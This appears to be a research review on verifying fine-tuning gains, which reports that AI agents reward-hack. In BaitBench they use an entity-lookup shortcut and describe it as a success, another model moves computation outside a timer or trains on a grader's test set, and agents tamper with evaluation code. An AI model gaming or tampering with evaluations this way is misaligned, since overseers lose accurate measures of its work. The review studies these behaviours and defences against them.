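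They then tried the version without those rules on school maths, adding one line from autoresearch that told the agent to log every experiment. The agent had cheated in two of three runs without the line, and in none of three with it. They saw no clear cheating in autoresearch itself, even when they pressured the agent with impossible targets. These samples are very small, and a similar instruction made no difference in their main experiment.

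### A shortcut in the data

In that main experiment, BaitBench, agents had to predict a number or a yes/no label from a table with 50 columns of features. They could see their scores on a public test set, while the researchers kept a second test set hidden. In one of the three tasks, every row belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict was

y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x stands for the features, β for weights that an honest model can learn, and b for an offset that is different for each entity and unrelated to the features. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could simply look up each entity's average. The hidden test had new entities, for which the lookup was useless.

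Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents about 180 times each. Two language models, given each final solution's score on the hidden test, judged whether the solution was reward hacking. On average, they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, partly because it often ran no experiments. In the runs where it logged at least one experiment, its rate was 46.8%, still the lowest of the seven.

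These rates are much higher than PostTrainBench's, but they don't measure the same thing. The judges also counted solutions that overfitted by accident, as long as the public score was far better than the hidden one. In half of the runs, no rule forbade the lookup, and the lookup would be sensible if the model only had to make predictions for known users. The agents' instructions included a sample log that listed averaging the target by group as an ordinary experiment.

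In the other half of the runs, the instructions warned against leaks, duplicates and overlapping entities, so the lookup did break a rule. The overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether the shortcut was valid but submitted it anyway in about a third of the runs where both judges found that it had reward hacked. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never questioned the shortcut and usually described it as a success.

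As the tables grew from 100 rows to 100,000, the share of runs judged to be reward hacking fell from 70.7% to 47.9%, but there was no such fall on the task with overlapping entities. This is consistent with the distinction between cheating and overfitting, because a larger table makes an accidental fit less likely but doesn't make the lookup less effective.

### Training tasks in a system card, and locked evaluators

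Developers have seen similar behavior in their own tests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, notes reward hacking in tests of automated AI research. An online summary, *Reward Hacking*, describes two cases. In a task to speed up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test set and trained on it.

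A companion page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, adds that the model ran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement, which comes close to deliberate selection bias. With normally distributed noise, the best of 160 identical runs should be about 2.7 standard deviations better than the average, even if no single run breaks a rule. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often Mythos Preview behaves this way. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to have broken its rules mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

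In tests so far, technical barriers have worked better than warnings. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark by Yonas Atinafu and Robin Cohen, agents tried to tamper with the evaluation code in about half of ordinary runs. Locking that code eliminated the attempts, though runs took 25% to 31% longer. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and checked each step separately, which cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% while the models completed almost as many jobs as before.

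Locking the scoring code does not stop an agent from training on test data it can read. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that tampered with the scoring code and others that trained on test data. Each defence alone blocked only one kind of attack, and they had to combine the defences to stop both.

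## How can one tell whether a tuned model has really improved?

The most reliable way to tell whether a tuned model has improved is to compare it with its starting point several times, each time ruling out another explanation for the higher score. Retraining with the same recipe helps rule out a lucky training run, and testing on new questions helps rule out luck on the old questions or memory of them. Testing on another benchmark of the same skill removes much of the gain that is specific to the original benchmark's format. The gain that remains is the best available estimate of how much the model's capability has improved, but confirming a small gain takes thousands of questions.

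The table lists the checks in the order in which one would do them.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the baseline, trial budget and pass mark | Goals that shift after the results come in | Tuning that somebody did earlier by hand | Very little |
| Set aside a confirmation set | Luck with the search questions | Gains that depend on the benchmark's format | Questions that the search can't use |
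| Score outside the agent's workspace | Tampering with the scoring | Test questions that the agent finds online | Extra software, slower trials |
| Log every trial | How many chances luck had | Trials outside the log | Very little |
| Retrain with new seeds | Lucky training runs | Adaptation to the search questions | A full training run per seed |
| Tune the baseline equally hard | Gains that any tuning would bring | Flaws in the benchmark itself | As much compute as the search |
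| Test on fresh questions | Luck with the old questions, or memory of them | Gains that depend on the format | Writing and checking questions |
| Test on another benchmark of the skill | Benchmark-specific gains | Tricks that work on both benchmarks | Evaluation time |
| Test untargeted skills | Damage to other abilities | Skills that nobody tests | Evaluation time |
| Audit the training data | Copied test questions | Paraphrases, undisclosed data | Searching all the data |

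### Before and during the search

The baseline should be the strongest version of the starting model that needs no tuning. In PostTrainBench, that would have been the untrained model with worked examples in its prompt. The user should also decide in advance how many trials to run and what result would count as success. Otherwise, the user may be tempted to extend the search until the score looks good enough.

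The confirmation set should be a random sample of the same kind of questions. Choosing questions that the untrained model failed can exaggerate the improvement, as Schröder (2026) shows in *The Frontier Must Grow*. Schröder trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three rounds to predict what short programs print, and repeated the experiment four times. The exam had 889 programs, all of which the untrained model had got wrong in four attempts. The first round raised the average score from 1.3% to 13.0%. But on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, drawn without regard to the untrained model's answers, the score rose only from 8.3% to 8.7% after that round.

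Most of the first gain came from the way Schröder had chosen the questions. A model that gets a question right one time in five has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row (0.8⁴ = 0.41), and its score on an exam made of questions it failed this way is almost certain to rise. The later gains carried over better to the fresh exam, where the second and third rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 points, compared with 6.0 and 5.7 on the old one. The fresh exam also covered more kinds of program, which may explain some of the difference.

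During the search, a separate program should score each trial and return only totals, as in the protocol of Hambardzumyan and colleagues. The confirmation set should stay closed until the search is over, as it did in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Schröder's scoring program runs both models itself and drops any exam question that exactly matches a program from the training data. Before the main experiment, it also compared the untrained model with itself and found no difference on any of the 889 questions. Such a comparison takes little time and can expose a noisy or broken set-up.

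### How many questions the confirmation set needs

Miller recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing only their averages. Suppose the baseline and the tuned model answer the same n questions. Give each question +1 if only the tuned model gets it right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these numbers is the gain, g. If the models disagree on a share d of the questions, the variance is d − g², which is close to d when the gain is small. The standard error of the measured gain is therefore about

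√(d/n)

A measured gain is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, the measured gain would fall short half the time. To pass 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Setting g = 2.80√(d/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 d / g²

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the same relationship to calculate the smallest gain that a test of a given size can reliably detect. If two models disagree on 10% of questions and the true gain is 2 points, the test needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02², or 1,960 questions, to detect it reliably.

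| True gain | Disagreement 5% | Disagreement 10% | Disagreement 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 245 questions | 490 | 1,225 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 19,600 |

Assuming a disagreement of 10% can be too optimistic for a hard benchmark. Wang's measurements imply that the disagreement d is usually about p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions the models get right. That is 25% for models that get half the questions right, and 9% for models that get 90% right. At 25%, one can reliably detect only gains of 6.6 points or more with GPQA's 448 questions.

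Closely related models may disagree on fewer questions, but a small test can still fail to tell them apart. On *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of routing decisions, the five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on average on only 3.6% of the 322 questions. The benchmark uses a stricter 1% significance level, at which it could reliably detect only gaps of at least 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five was 2.8 points.

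Large benchmarks can also fail to separate models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the fact that results on questions about the same subject tend to be correlated. Kotawala also warns that a tempting shortcut with three common sample-size calculators gives about half the number of questions needed.

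If more questions aren't available, asking each one several times helps. Wang estimates that when two models answer each of HumanEval's 164 programming problems once, the gap between their scores must be about 8 points to be significant. Averaging many answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

### Retraining and an equally tuned baseline

The formula above compares two particular trained models and doesn't show whether the recipe would produce an equally good model again. Schröder retrained four models on the same data with new seeds. In the most uneven case, the old and new versions disagreed on 144 of the 2,340 questions, of which one version answered 87 correctly and the other 57. That lead of 30 questions is 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant in a question-by-question test, even though the two versions differed only in their seeds.

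Suppose scores vary between training runs with standard deviation σ. If one trains each recipe m times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/m). By the same reasoning as before, detecting a gain g takes about

m ≈ 15.7 σ² / g²

runs of each recipe. A 2-point gain takes four runs each if σ is 1 point and 16 if σ is 2 points. In practice one needs one or two more, because σ itself is uncertain. This is cheap for a five-minute autoresearch model but may be out of reach for a large one. A modest gain from one expensive run is therefore weak evidence about the recipe, however many questions the test has.

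Retraining shows whether the recipe works, but not whether the agent's search was better than ordinary tuning. That comparison should give a standard optimiser the same starting recipe, compute and search set, and score its best result on the same final tests.

Schröder ran a similar comparison between three rounds of training and one. In the three-round experiment, the model proposed new practice programs in each round and scored 16.7% on the fresh exam at the end. A single round of training on the same number of programs, all proposed by the untrained model, reached 14.6%. The untrained model scored 8.3%, so most of the improvement came without repeated rounds. The remaining 2.1-point difference was too uncertain to attribute to repetition.

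### Fresh and rewritten questions

A large, unseen confirmation set already provides fresh questions. But if the benchmark is public, its questions may be in the training data, so writing new ones is safer.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, automated much of this for maths. A language model turns each problem into a template, with one program to choose new values and another to compute the answer. If the original problem has Alice giving away 2 of her 5 apples, a new version might have Bob giving away 13 of 40. The answer program must first reproduce the known answer to the original. Experts checked 220 of the competition-level questions and accepted all of them. Sixteen models then answered the original and new questions, with these average scores:

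| Benchmark | Original questions | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely known) | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely known) | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, widely known for longer) | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME exams. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the original problems. The same process barely changed the scores on GSM8K, an easy and well-known benchmark, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less well known, so harder problems probably don't explain the drop on AIME.

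Some doubt remains because each AIME exam has only 30 problems, and problem setters may choose numbers that allow a neat solution, which new numbers could spoil. The reported margin of error for AIME 2024, a drop of 11.4 to 17.0 points, covers differences between models but not the choice of problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest a stronger test, rewriting an exam published after the models' training ended. If familiarity explains the drop, scores shouldn't fall when that exam is rewritten.

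The evidence from programming supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 89 coding tasks before and after changes to their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper includes no comparison with little-known tasks, so the changes may simply have made the tasks harder.

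Comparing scores on older and newer questions raises the same problem. On *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, some models did worse on recent puzzles. The models may have seen fewer of the recent puzzles in training, or those puzzles may be harder. Only 56 puzzles came from after the cutoff date, so the standard error of the difference was about 8 points, too large to tell which explanation is right.

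It is best to test the baseline on the new questions as well as the tuned model. If the baseline falls from 52% to 47% and the tuned model from 60% to 55%, the new questions are probably harder, but the tuned model still leads by 8 points. If only the tuned model falls, part of its gain was specific to the old questions. As with the new ImageNet test, this correction isn't perfect, because a harder test can change the gap between two models.

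A drop in the score is also not evidence of overfitting if the scoring rule has changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% under a stricter rule that required four correct answers to each of the four variants.

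Most of this fall comes from small errors adding up. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of the questions correctly on all four tries. If its failures were independent across questions, it would get whole groups right 77% of the time (0.938⁴), close to the actual figure of 80.5%. The original questions and their variants were also about equally hard on average, so there is little reason to think the models had adapted to the originals.

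The stricter rule, which requires every repeated answer to be right, is still worth using because a model that is right on average may not be reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. A tuning agent that optimises average accuracy could leave most of this unreliability in place.

Variants of a question can differ in difficulty even when they look alike. In one of Kelly's groups, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three, although reviewers had checked that all four used the same logic. A check with rewritten questions therefore needs many problems, because a few striking failures are weak evidence of overfitting.

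### Other benchmarks, other skills and the training data

The next test should cover the same skill with a different answer format and questions from another source. If the agent tuned the model on multiple-choice science questions, this test could require short written answers. A gain on both tests is much better evidence of scientific knowledge than a larger gain on multiple choice alone.

The user should also test skills that the agent wasn't scored on. In Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, a model got better at fixing software but lost more than half of its function-calling score. The sample-size formula applies to losses too. With 200 questions and 25% disagreement, a test can reliably detect only losses of about 10 points or more, so finding "no significant loss" on a small test is weak evidence that the model kept the skill.

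The last check is to search the training data for exact and near copies of test questions. The search should include any text that another language model wrote for the agent. The starting model may also have been trained on test questions, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a way to check for this without access to the training data. The researchers gave a base model some solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the test. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions and 80% of GSM8K's questions with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% for HumanEval and 0.8% for GSM8K.

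Only complete matches counted, so the test could miss a model that had seen paraphrases. When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among four models. That correction is severe, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised.

If a tuning agent starts from a model trained on leaked benchmark questions, comparing the tuned model with the original can be misleading, even though both were exposed to the same questions. Training on the answer format could raise the score by making it easier for the model to produce answers it had already memorised. Testing both models on fresh questions would reveal such a gain, even if the agent's own training data contained no benchmark questions.

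### A worked audit

In an invented example, an agent raises a model's average on a benchmark suite from a baseline of 52 to 60. The user repeats the training several times with the winning recipe, and the new models average 58.5. On fresh questions of the same kind they average 57, while the baseline model still gets 52, so the new questions seem to be about as hard as the old ones. On another benchmark of the same skill, the retrained models beat the baseline by 1.5 points.

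| Calculation | Points | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 60 − 58.5 | 1.5 | Lucky runs |
| 58.5 − 57 | 1.5 | The particular questions |
| (57 − 52) − 1.5 | 3.5 | The benchmark's form |
| Gain on the other benchmark | 1.5 | Capability |
| Total | 8.0 | |

The points gained from lucky runs are selection bias. The points gained from the particular questions could also be selection bias, or the model may have learned some of the answers. If the data audit finds test questions, part of the gain is illegitimate. The 3.5 points from the benchmark's form are a benchmark-specific gain.

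These figures have margins of error. Suppose the old suite and the fresh test have 4,000 questions each, and the tuned model and the baseline disagree on 20% of them. The gain on the fresh questions then has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the 5-point gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 1.5 points attributed to the particular questions is the difference between the gains on the two tests. It has a standard error of about 1 point and could easily be due to chance. Confirming the 1.5-point gain on the other benchmark would take about 7,000 questions at the same rate of disagreement.

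Dividing the gain between capability and the benchmark's form would be imprecise even with unlimited questions. A point on one benchmark doesn't represent the same improvement as a point on another. If both use multiple choice, some of the 1.5 points attributed to capability may come from that format. If the other benchmark tests a different part of the skill, some of the 3.5 points attributed to form may be real capability that it didn't measure.

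Benchmarks that seem to test the same thing can differ a lot. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares the code changes that several benchmarks require. SWE-bench and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mainly of fixing reported software problems, yet they fell into different groups on all three of the paper's measures. Testing a tuned model on several other benchmarks would show how much its estimated improvement depends on the choice of benchmark.

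A fair report would give the gain as 5 points on questions of this kind and 1.5 points elsewhere. Which figure matters more depends on whether the model's users need the benchmark's format.

### Private tests and worn-out tests

Keeping questions private keeps them out of training data and away from agents with internet access, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line work. After the repairs, the average pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80%. On another task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the checking program had lacked the correct answer and accepted wrong outputs. An agent that tuned a model against the faulty version could have learned to produce those wrong outputs.

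A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the test questions and let independent reviewers see the rest. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the others private. Models ranked almost the same on the public sample as on the full test (rank correlation 0.97). Outsiders can judge the style and quality of the questions from such a sample, but they could still miss a mistake in the private part.

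A confirmation set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Once its result influences the next search, it becomes part of the search set, even if no agent ever sees a question. Schröder used the original exam in four series of experiments and chose each new design after seeing the earlier totals, which is one reason for drawing the fresh exam. Choosing the best of several results also inflates the score. If a team tests ten equally good models on a confirmation set of 2,000 questions and publishes the best score, that score will be about 1.2 points too high on average, assuming each model gets half the questions right and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

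The Ladder and the reusable holdout slow overfitting to a reused test by releasing less information, but their guarantees require very large tests. Replacing the questions is simpler where a program can compute the answers. Cheng and colleagues paid about $11 to turn each AIME problem into a template, and each new question generated from it costs almost nothing. If an agent has already used questions from those templates in a search, changing the numbers isn't enough, because the model may have learned the templates. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend holding back entire templates to test whether a model can solve new kinds of problems.
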